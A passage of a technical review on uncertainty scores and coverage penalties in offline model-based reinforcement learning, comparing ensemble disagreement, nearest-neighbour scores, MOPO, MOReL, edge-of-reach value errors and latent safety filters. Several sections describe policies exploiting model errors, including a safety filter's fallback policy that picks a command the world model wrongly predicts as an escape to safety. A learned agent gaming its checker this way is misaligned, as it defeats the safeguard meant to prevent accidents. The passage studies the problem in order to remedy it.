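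The last two scores depend on a random choice. The log-likelihood variance is the variance of the log densities that all the members assign to a sample $s'$ drawn from one of them. In the example, this is 2.4 if $s'$ is the second member's mean and 94 if it is the third's. The leave-one-out divergence measures how much a randomly chosen member's distribution differs from $P_{-i}$, a single Gaussian that combines the others. In the example, this is 0.96 for the second member and 9.2 for the third.

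Scores that take a maximum also grow with ensemble size. If the members' predictions of one variable are independent draws from a Gaussian, the largest difference among them averages 2.3 standard deviations for five members and 3.1 for ten. A threshold tuned for five members would therefore raise more alarms with ten, even if the predictions are no less accurate. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble variance and standard deviation changed much less as they added models, but no single ensemble size matched error best in every case.

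### Measuring whether a score tracks error

The scores have different units and ranges, so Lu and colleagues compared how they order transitions. Here are five transitions, listed by model error.

| Transition | Model error | Error rank | Score | Score rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.02 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 0.03 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| E | 0.90 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |

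Spearman's rank correlation compares the two columns of ranks. With no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a transition's two ranks and $n$ is the number of transitions. The squared differences here add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.70$. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no tendency either way, and −1 means reversed order.

For a planner that only has to avoid large errors, detection matters more than the full order. Suppose errors above 0.1 count as large, which makes D and E the cases to detect. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen large error has a higher score than a randomly chosen small one. Of the six possible pairs, only D and B are in the wrong order, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. (The curve in question plots the share of large errors detected against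 the share of false alarms as the threshold varies.)

Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither measure, so both can be perfect even when the scores are far too small to use as estimates of the error.

### Data from other policies, and replayed rollouts

Lu and colleagues used D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, and Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, collected by policies ranging from random to expert. In the transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on the others for the same robot. The test data include behaviour absent from the training data, but none of it comes from policies that used the model.

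Their other test looks for the errors that a search through the model produces. They proceeded as follows.

1. Train several policies inside the learned model, with no penalty for uncertainty.
2. Keep the five policies whose return the model overestimates most.
3. Generate imagined rollouts with these policies and record every score at every step.
4. Load each imagined state and action into the true simulator, and compare the next state it returns with the model's prediction.

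The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared error, averaged over the datasets and 12 random seeds.

| Score | HalfCheetah: transfer | HalfCheetah: replay | Hopper: transfer | Hopper: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
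| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or tied for best in every column. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with model error fell from 0.82 on other policies' data to 0.61 on replayed rollouts, a drop much larger than the variation between seeds. On Hopper, it stayed at 0.79. If scores and errors follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the higher-scored of two random transitions has the larger error 81% of the time at a correlation of 0.82 and 72% of the time at 0.61.

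The HalfCheetah result shows that a score can perform better on recorded data than in the rollouts where a policy will use it. Lu and colleagues conclude that the field needs scores that detect the errors that arise in practice. Even the replay test may be too easy, because its policies were trained without a penalty. A policy trained to keep a score low could end up in states where the model has errors that the score misses.

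The replay also measures only single-step error from each imagined state. Suppose a rollout has the cart moving at 3 m/s when the same actions would have brought the real cart to 1 m/s. If the model correctly predicts what happens next to a cart at 3 m/s, the replay records an error of zero, although the rollout is already wrong by 2 m/s. Some imagined states may also be physically impossible. The simulator accepted nearly all the imagined states, but Lu and colleagues had to clip extreme values to between −10 and 10.

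### Large errors and large distances

Lu and colleagues also measured the distance from each imagined state and action to its nearest neighbour in the training data, which let them examine whether the scores were detecting model error or distance from the data. They labelled the transitions above a chosen percentile of error, did the same for distance, and used each score to detect both groups. These are the results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots.

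| Cut-off | AUC: large error | AUC: large distance | Average precision: large error | Average precision: large distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 95th percentile | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 99th percentile | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

At the 90th percentile, the ensemble disagreement score detected large model errors with an area under the curve of 0.90, but it detected large distances from the training data with an area of only 0.79. Ensemble disagreement is therefore better understood as an imperfect error detector than as a measure of coverage. At the 99th percentile, the gap narrows to 0.03, so the score detected the most distant points nearly as well as the largest errors.

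An area under the ROC curve of 0.90 still allows many false alarms, because large errors are rare. Average precision measures the share of flagged transitions that have large errors, averaged over thresholds. With large errors defined as those above the 90th percentile, the ensemble standard deviation reached an average precision of 0.55, compared with about 0.10 for a random score. A planner that rejects every flagged transition would therefore discard many accurate predictions.

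The two weakest scores showed the opposite pattern: they were better at detecting distance than error. At the 90th percentile, the log-likelihood variance had an area of 0.74 for distance and 0.66 for error, and the leave-one-out divergence had areas of 0.68 and 0.59. Scores computed from the same ensemble can therefore differ in whether they follow coverage or accuracy more closely.

None of these figures directly measures how well distance predicts error, but one of the Hopper rollouts contains both kinds of mismatch from the cart table. The model's prediction was badly wrong at one point where the states and actions closely resembled the training data, and accurate at another where they were far from it. Lu and colleagues chose this rollout as an illustration and don't report how common either case was.

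They also observed that large distances tended to follow large errors. This makes sense if a bad prediction carries the rollout away from the data. A distance check on the current state and action would then detect the departure one step after the error that caused it. On most datasets, error and distance both rose with the number of steps, but within a single rollout the error came in spikes, and later predictions were often accurate again.

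### Feature collapse

Lu and colleagues suggest that one reason ensembles miss distant points is feature collapse, in which inputs that are far apart can have nearly identical internal features. The network's later layers compute the output from these features, so they must give almost the same output for both inputs.

For example, a unit that computes $\tanh(F)$ from a push of $F$ newtons outputs 0.9999 for a push of 5 newtons and 1.0000 for 8. If all the units in every ensemble member flatten out like this, the members will agree at 8 newtons nearly as well as at 5, where they had training data. They will also predict about the same speed for both pushes, which is wrong if the cart's response is still proportional to force.

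Collapse is harmless when the prediction doesn't depend on the lost difference. A given push changes a cart's speed by the same amount anywhere on a level track, so a network can discard position when it predicts speed. A cart ten metres beyond the recorded section is far from the training data by distance, but the ensemble members' agreement about its speed is justified.

Feature collapse can therefore explain why disagreement is low at a distant point, but it doesn't determine whether the prediction there is correct. Lu and colleagues didn't examine the networks' features, so feature collapse is only a possible cause of the low disagreement in their ensemble. The members may instead have learned a rule that holds beyond the training data. The ensemble's high area under the curve for detecting errors suggests that its predictions were accurate at many of the distant points it failed to flag.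 Lu and colleagues propose that these accurate out-of-distribution predictions may be part of why training on model-generated data succeeds.

### Searching the data instead

*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its method replaces the ensemble score with a search for the nearest recorded transition, and it tracked model error better than the ensemble scores tested in the paper.

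SUMO joins the state $s$, the action $a$ and the predicted next state $\hat s'$ into one vector $v$, and finds the closest vector $v_{\mathrm{near}}$ among the recorded transitions. The score is

$$u = \log\left(\lVert v - v_{\mathrm{near}}\rVert_2 + 1\right).$$

The formula comes from an estimate of the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the data, which measures how improbable the predictions are under the recorded transitions. The formula's correlation with error was almost the same when it used the fifth or tenth nearest neighbour instead of the first.

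Qiao and colleagues ran a replay test on 15 D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. For each dataset, they trained a policy in the model without a penalty, rolled it out for 100 steps from each of 100 recorded states, and compared all 10,000 predictions with the simulator. Averaged over the datasets, the rank correlation with error was 0.83 for SUMO, 0.71 for the maximum pairwise difference, 0.70 for the maximum predicted variance and 0.14 for the leave-one-out divergence. SUMO ranked highest on 11 of the 15 datasets. Qiao and colleagues left out the ensemble standard deviation, which did best in the tests of Lu and colleagues but beat the maximum pairwise difference by only 0.02 to 0.04.

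Qiao and colleagues repeated the search on six of the datasets with parts of the vector removed. The advantage came from including the predicted next state.

| Score | Mean rank correlation with error |
|---|---|
| SUMO: state, action and predicted next state | 0.83 |
| SUMO: state and action | 0.63 |
| SUMO: state and predicted next state | 0.56 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.70 |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.69 |

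When the search uses only the state and action, it measures distance from the training data in the usual sense, and it did worse than both ensemble scores. This agrees with the results of Lu and colleagues. When the predicted next state is added, the score also depends on the prediction. Suppose the data contain a 3-newton push from some state that led to a speed of 0.60 m/s, and the model predicts 0.75 m/s for the same state and push. The distance between the state-action pairs is zero, but the distance between the full transitions is 0.15, which equals the model's error.

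SUMO works best close to the data. As the nearest recorded transition gets farther away, its next state becomes a worse guide to what the model should predict, and SUMO's score behaves more like an ordinary distance. Even if the model extrapolates correctly to a push of 8 newtons, the score will be high.

### The same comparison on recent world models

HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are small, deterministic benchmarks, with at most 17 numbers in each state and six in each action. Distance and disagreement may both behave differently in the latent states of a world model.

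Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared the two on Cheetah, a version of the same running task. She tested LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a world model trained partly to predict reward. She gave each model and the simulator the same starting states and five-action sequences, and measured the error at the end. Unlike the replay test, this includes error that builds up over the steps. The table shows rank correlations with error over three training runs of each model.

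| World model | Disagreement | Distance from the training data | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

Disagreement was clearly better than distance for both kinds of model, as in the older experiments, and an equal mix of the two was slightly worse than disagreement alone. Vakalis had fixed the equal mix in advance because it had improved the ranking by 0.024 on a third kind of model, PreJEPA. A combination that helps with one family of models may therefore need retesting on another.

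For the PreJEPA models, disagreement was informative about error near the training data but nearly useless away from it, where it matters most for planning. The five predictors were trained separately on top of one shared image encoder. Their disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.678 when the test behaviour came from a policy trained on the task, but only 0.027, with an interval that includes zero, when it came from random actions. In a follow-up, unfamiliar starting situations and unfamiliar actions each weakened the correlation. All of these results come from one simulated task, so they don't show which other models have the problem.

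Other work on latent states reports related failures. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement could fall during long imagined rollouts while the true error grew. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that earlier uncertainty measures barely changed, or changed in the wrong direction, as a rollout drifted.

### Correct order, wrong size

Ensemble disagreement can rank predictions well by error without being a good estimate of how large the error is. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined RWM-U, a world model that predicts a four-legged robot's joint and body measurements instead of images. RWM-U uses the disagreement between its five ensemble members as a penalty on reward. Over 100-step forecasts, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error.

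Part of such a correlation can arise because error and disagreement both tend to grow over a rollout. Singh checked for this by ranking the same predictions by step number alone, and ranking by disagreement did better. However, the recordings cover one robot with one gait, in ten episodes of 20 seconds, and the released files don't show whether the model had trained on them. The result may therefore be weak evidence about data outside the model's training set.

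The disagreement was much too small to be an accurate estimate of the error. If it were a correct standard deviation for Gaussian errors, 68% of the errors would fall within it. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. One cause is that the released code averages the five predictions after every step and uses that average as every member's next input. The members' errors accumulate over the rollout, but their differences don't, because all members start each step from the same state. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%.

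The members also share a trunk, a network that summarises the robot's recent history before five separate output layers make their predictions. If the trunk gives two different situations the same summary, all five output layers receive the same input. Feature collapse in the trunk would therefore affect every member at once, whereas separately trained networks might lose different information.

Each member of RWM-U outputs a variance too, but the way it was trained makes that variance useless as a warning. The loss is the squared error of a sample from the predicted distribution. For a sample $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, the expected loss is

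$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\right] = (\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.$$

This loss is lowest at $\sigma=0$, however inaccurate the mean is. Maximum likelihood would instead make $\sigma^2$ match the average squared error on the training data. The maximum predicted variance, which did fairly well in Lu and colleagues' tests, could therefore fail completely in a model with the same architecture but a different loss.

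Singh partly corrected the size of the disagreement by multiplying it by a separate factor for each forecast length. When the factors were fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, about the right share of errors fell within one standard deviation, but too few fell within two, so the largest errors were still underestimated. A larger penalty weight would be enough if disagreement were too small by the same factor everywhere. In RWM-U, however, the shortfall grows with rollout length, so no single weight makes the penalty match the accumulated error at every step.

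## Penalising uncertain predictions, and a test with exact dynamics

Lu and colleagues could compare ensemble scores with real errors because they had a simulator. Most work in offline reinforcement learning judges a score indirectly, by subtracting it from the reward and checking whether the resulting policy improves. Two experiments cast doubt on the usual inference that an improvement means the score detects model error. One used the true error as the penalty, and the other removed the error altogether.

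### A lower bound on the real return

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derives its penalty from a bound on how much a policy's return in the learned model can exceed its return in the real system. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1.

Imagine running a policy in the model for $j$ steps and then switching to the real system. Switching one step later replaces a single real transition with a predicted one, so the return changes only because the policy continues from a different state. Adding up these changes over all $j$ gives the whole gap between the return in the model, $\hat J(\pi)$, and the real return, $J(\pi)$:

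$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[V(\hat s')] - \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Here $V$ is the real return from a state onwards, $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state and $s'$ is the real one. The outer average is over imagined rollouts, so an error matters only if it occurs where the policy goes in the model and changes the real return from the next state onwards.

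Nobody knows $V$ in advance, so Yu and colleagues replace $G$ with an upper bound. If every reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then $V$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $|G|$ is at most that number times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. Now let $u(s,a)$ be any estimate that is never smaller than this distance, and let $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Then

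$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

Training a policy on the penalised reward $r - \lambda u$ thus maximises a lower bound on its real return. Suppose $\lambda = 2$, and the model predicts returns of 100 for policy A and 80 for policy B, with error estimates that sum to 30 and 5. The penalised returns are 40 and 70, so training selects B, which will earn at least 70, over A, which could earn anything from 40 to 160.

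The floor can be very low. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99 times the largest reward, so a total variation distance of 0.01 cancels 99% of the largest reward a step can give.

The practical algorithm departs from the derivation. No one can compute a $u$ that is guaranteed to be large enough, so Yu and colleagues use the maximum predicted variance of an ensemble instead, and choose $\lambda$ by trying several values. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, but find it "sufficiently accurate to achieve good performance in practice", inferring its accuracy from the policy's return.

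Returns were higher with the penalty. On twelve D4RL datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7, while MBPO, the algorithm it extends, averaged 23.5 without a penalty. MOPO scored higher on eleven of the twelve.

### Using the true error as the penalty

Yu and colleagues also ran their method with other penalties, including the real prediction error taken from the simulator. Two of their tasks use standard datasets. The other two reward a different behaviour from the one the data was collected for. A robot recorded while running has to jump, and a four-legged robot recorded while running straight ahead has to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns.

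| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed data | Walker2d, mixed data | Jump | 30-degree run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Maximum predicted variance (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

Some penalty was clearly necessary on the two tasks with new goals. Yu and colleagues also note that MOPO performed similarly to the version with the true error, and take this as evidence that their uncertainty estimate works.

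The HalfCheetah column doesn't support that reading very well, because the predicted variance did no better than no penalty, while the true error raised the return by 9%. On the jumping task, the true error did slightly worse than the predicted variance, although no score can track model error better than the error itself. One possible reason is that the derivation requires $G$, the effect of an error on later reward, and a large error in a joint that isn't used in jumping has little effect. A gap of this size could also come from differences in how well each penalty weight suits the task. Either way, a score that tracks error better can produce a lower return.

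The penalty also doesn't make up for missing data. At 30 degrees, MOPO's policy beat the best recorded run (a return of 2,531 against 2,312). At 45 degrees its return was lower than the best run's, at 60 degrees it was less than half the best run's, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

One reviewer of the MOPO paper objected that the penalty measures randomness in the system, which the simulated robots don't have, instead of missing data. The reviewer suspected that MOPO worked for some reason other than the one in the derivation. Another reviewer wrote that without the theory, the method is a regulariser that happened to work. Lu and colleagues later found that the predicted variance did rise with model error, which partly answers the first objection.

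### Ending rollouts in a penalised state

A penalty like MOPO's lets a policy pass through a region where the model is uncertain if the reward beyond it is large enough. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by dividing all state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a policy chooses an unknown pair, the imagined rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

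In theory, a pair is known if the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. A pair that the model predicts correctly still counts as unknown if nobody can establish that the prediction is correct. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four models and call a pair unknown when any two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

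They prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model can't exceed its real return by more than an allowance for errors inside the known region. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this allowance covers 99% of the range of possible returns. The pessimistic model may also undervalue a good policy that leaves the known region, by an amount proportional to $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps before it leaves. This amount is up to 90% of the range for a policy that leaves after 10 steps, and less than 1% for one that leaves after 500 steps.

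On simulated robots, the return in the pessimistic model followed the real return closely during training and never substantially exceeded it. Without the HALT state, policies for three of the four robots improved at first and then deteriorated after a few hundred updates, as expected if they had begun to exploit the model. The comparison of predicted with real returns is better evidence about the detector than a benchmark score. But a detector that classified far too much as unknown would also keep the pessimistic return below the real one.

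The two methods' results on D4RL give another reason not to judge an uncertainty score by how well the method using it performs. Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. Yet Lu and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues both found that the two methods' uncertainty scores tracked model error about equally well. Much of the difference must come from the rest of the algorithm, including how it trains the policy and how long its rollouts are.

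### Replacing the model with the exact dynamics

If these penalties help because they compensate for model error, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else.

Exact dynamics leave no disagreement between ensemble members, so every penalty based on model uncertainty becomes zero. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE, a later method that also takes its penalty from an ensemble, then reduce to the same procedure. It starts imagined rollouts from recorded states, stops them after a few steps, and trains a policy and a value function on the results. The table compares MOBILE using a learned model with this procedure using the true dynamics. Each figure is an average over three D4RL datasets.

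| Robot | Learned model, with penalty | Exact dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 |

On Walker2d, policies went from near-expert to useless when a perfect model replaced the learned one. The collapse was less uniform on Hopper, where one dataset still gave a score of 71.5, and scores on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets hardly changed. Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions, and MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate.

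### How an untrained value spreads

The cause lies in how short rollouts interact with the value function. A value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Training adjusts it with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the policy's action in the next state. The estimate for one state thus relies on the estimate for the next, which is known as bootstrapping. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates.

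An agent moves along a line of positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying at position 0 earns a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. The recordings contain positions 0 to 2, and each imagined rollout starts at one of these positions and lasts two steps.

1. A rollout from position 2 can reach position 3 after one step and position 4 after two. No rollout can reach position 4 sooner.
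2. The step from 3 to 4 goes into the training data, so training sets the value of moving right from 3 to 0.9 times the value at 4.
3. Every rollout that reaches position 4 ends there. The training data therefore contain no step that starts at 4, and no update ever corrects its value. Suppose the network's initial guess is 20.
4. The value of moving right becomes 18 at position 3, 16.2 at position 2, 14.6 at position 1 and 13.1 at position 0.
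5. Since 13.1 is more than 10, the policy leaves the only place that earns a reward.

Every transition in this example is correct. If rollouts lasted a full episode, the agent would act from position 4 and earn nothing, which would lower the guess of 20.

Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. Several of these methods use one-step rollouts, where every imagined state that isn't among the recorded ones is edge-of-reach.

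In the example, the error stays at its initial size. In a neural network it can grow, because changing the value at position 3 also changes the output at position 4. Suppose the value at 4 is always 20% higher than the value at 3. Each round of updates then multiplies both by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, and a hundred rounds multiply them by about 2,200. The policy makes this growth more likely because it tends to select the actions with the most overestimated values.

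In the D4RL runs without a penalty, the values rose above $10^{10}$. Exploitation of the learned model can't explain this, because the model predicted ordinary rewards. On Walker2d, they averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the simulator. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of that size add up to about 400, while a value of $10^{10}$ would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step.

A small experiment provides the most direct evidence for the mechanism. An agent starts inside a square on a plane and moves exactly as commanded. Rollouts last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. Performance improved for about 25 epochs, but then the policy began moving toward states it had never tried, and eventually it went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Sims and colleagues repeated the run with correct values inserted only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in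 training, and this solved the problem completely.

### Correcting the values instead of the model

Outside a toy problem, the correct values aren't available. The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and bootstraps from the lowest:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s',\pi(s')).$$

The value functions roughly agree where they have had training data, so taking the minimum changes little there. At an edge-of-reach state they vary widely, so the minimum is low, which discourages the policy from going there. An extra term in the training objective keeps the value functions from becoming too similar.

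With exact dynamics, RAVL averaged 87.7 on HalfCheetah, 103.3 on Hopper and 97.0 on Walker2d. With learned models and no penalty on model uncertainty, it averaged 77.3 over twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, the best penalised method. So on these benchmarks, RAVL did nearly as well as MOBILE without estimating model error.

Sims and colleagues suggest that the older penalties worked because they dealt with edge-of-reach states by accident, as both model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states are more common far from the data. To support this, they compared MOPO's penalty with the spread of RAVL's value functions and found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. Even at the highest correlation, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

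### Consequences for coverage penalties

The experiment shows that good returns don't establish accurate error detection. A penalty on model uncertainty can compensate for a fault in the value function, and the benchmark score will look the same as if the penalty had caught errors in the model. Testing whether a detection score tracks model error requires measuring that error, as the replay tests did.

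Model error can still be harmful. The learned models for these robots are accurate over a few steps, so an error penalty has little to correct. Sims and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect both problems to occur together in harder settings. On tasks with camera images, they got better results by keeping a disagreement penalty alongside RAVL.

Their claim that all existing penalties fail with exact dynamics also applies only to penalties that a perfect model reduces to zero. Kim and Oh's count penalty depends on how many similar pairs the dataset contains, so it stays the same however good the model is, as does a penalty on distance or density. Such a penalty could still keep a policy away from edge-of-reach states when the dynamics are exact, although Sims and colleagues didn't test one. Coverage is a poor measure of model error because it doesn't depend on whether the model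 is right, but that might be an advantage here.

The result applies less clearly to MOReL than to MOPO. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes MOReL's claim that it does not need severely shortened rollouts, and long rollouts leave fewer states at the edge. The result therefore applies mainly to versions of MOReL that use the shared procedure's short rollouts.

### Planners without a value function

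The edge-of-reach problem can occur only when a method uses a learned value that training never corrects. Maes and colleagues' planner doesn't use a learned value, because it scores each rollout by its final distance from the goal. With exact dynamics, the planner could still fail for other reasons, but not because of bootstrapping.

When a coverage penalty improves such a planner, edge-of-reach states cannot be the reason. The improvement may come from better error detection, but staying close to expert recordings could also help, even with a perfect model. Some planners add a learned value at the end of each rollout to account for later reward. These planners can still have the edge-of-reach problem if their rollouts end in states where that value was not trained.

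Leaving out the value function creates a different problem, which *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates with a constructed example. A greedy action earns 1 per step for $H+1$ steps and then receives a penalty of $M$, but the learner looks only $H$ steps ahead. With $H = 5$ and $M = 100$, the greedy policy looks ideal over the horizon but actually earns $6 - 100 = -94$. No coverage diagnostic would give a warning, because the problem involves neither model error nor missing coverage.

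### Rollouts limited by uncertainty

Short rollouts cause edge-of-reach states, but long ones accumulate model error. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off between errors in the value function and errors in the model. Several recent methods set the length of each rollout according to uncertainty instead of fixing it in advance.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, build directly on the edge-of-reach analysis. Their method, NEUBAY, subtracts no penalty from the reward and ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold. After $H$ steps, the target for the value function is

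$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)).$$

The full method also gives the policy the history of earlier states, which this formula omits. The last term contains the value that may be untrained. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. NEUBAY's rollouts routinely last 64 to 512 steps, and versions restricted to short rollouts failed because their values were severely overestimated. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading penalised methods and set new best results on seven.

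Ni and colleagues also argue against penalties with an example in which an agent can choose between two slot machines, but its data contain only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. In their experiment, ensemble disagreement was about ten times larger for the second machine, so a large enough penalty kept the agent on the first machine forever, even when the second paid better. An agent without a penalty tried the second machine briefly and then settled on the better one, losing a little when the second was worse. It's impossible to tell from the data which machine is better, but a penalized agent acts as if the second is worse. The argument assumes that trying the second machine does little harm, whereas a robot trying unfamiliar actions near a staircase could fall.

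How the learner counts future reward after a rollout stops also matters. Ni and colleagues distinguish truncation, after which the learner still estimates future reward, from termination, after which it counts future reward as zero. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses termination when a rollout enters a flagged region, and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a pessimistic model like MOReL's with a reward of zero in the final state. Zero is pessimistic only if continuing would earn a positive total reward. A robot that loses 1 unit of reward per step until it finishes a task would gain by entering a flagged region to end the rollout early. MOReL's reward of $-\kappa$ removes that incentive if $\kappa$ is large enough.

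A threshold on each step's disagreement can miss many small errors that add up. The Infoprop method, from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), instead keeps a running total of how far model error has corrupted a rollout and ends the rollout when the total is too high. According to the paper, this allows considerably longer rollouts that stay more consistent with real data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes the total as the information about the environment lost by querying the model.

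In *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) keep the penalty but base it on the gradient of the data's log density. They argue that existing penalties are inaccurate where the density changes sharply, as it may at a robot's joint limits. They report higher benchmark scores than recent competitors, which is again indirect evidence about error.

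Uncertainty can also limit rollouts during model training. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained a model of a four-legged robot on the model's own multi-step predictions and stopped each rollout when the disagreement among five output layers became too large. Rollouts grew longer as the model improved. The table shows the prediction error (on normalised states) and the total number of rollout steps used in training.

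| Rollouts in training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Cut by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Cutting rollouts by disagreement saved 72% of the steps, but using shorter rollouts saved 66%, so the lower error over 160 steps is the clearer benefit. That lower error may come from gradually lengthening the rollouts alone. The comparison includes only fixed lengths. Adding a preset schedule that lengthened rollouts at the same pace would show whether disagreement contributed anything.

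## Familiar-looking predictions from unfamiliar transitions

A world model can respond to an unfamiliar situation by predicting a familiar one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two regions, a circle and a rectangle. The training images never show the car inside the rectangle. For actions that would take the car into the rectangle, the world model predicts that it jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map.

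The training data cover the predicted state well, so a diagnostic that examines only that state detects no problem. But the data don't include the transition that led to it. One likely reason for the jump to a familiar state is that training fits the predictor to encodings of recorded images, so its outputs tend to resemble places where the car has been, even when its input doesn't.

### How a jump defeats a safety filter

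Seo and colleagues study safety filters, programs that check each action a controller proposes and replace it if it would make an accident unavoidable. Their filter relies on a value computed in the world model:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\right\}.$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the predicted next latent state, and $\ell(z)$ is the output of a classifier, positive for safe states and negative for failures. $V(z)$ is the lowest value of $\ell$ the car will reach if it takes the best available actions, so a negative $V(z)$ means that the car can no longer avoid failing. The formula resembles the one Kang and colleagues used for density.

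Suppose the car is so close to the rectangle that no steering command can keep it out. The true values of $\ell$ over the next steps are 1, 1 and −1, so $V$ is −1, and the filter rejects any action that leads to this position. If the model instead predicts that the car is safe on the third step, the values are 1, 1 and 1, so $V$ is 1, and the filter allows those actions.

The maximum over actions makes this worse. If only one steering command triggers a jump in the model, the maximum selects that command. The filter is meant to prevent accidents, but its fallback policy learns to exploit the model by using that command as an escape.

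### Scoring the state and action

The remedy, which Seo and colleagues call UNISafe, treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure in its own right. It replaces $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\},$$

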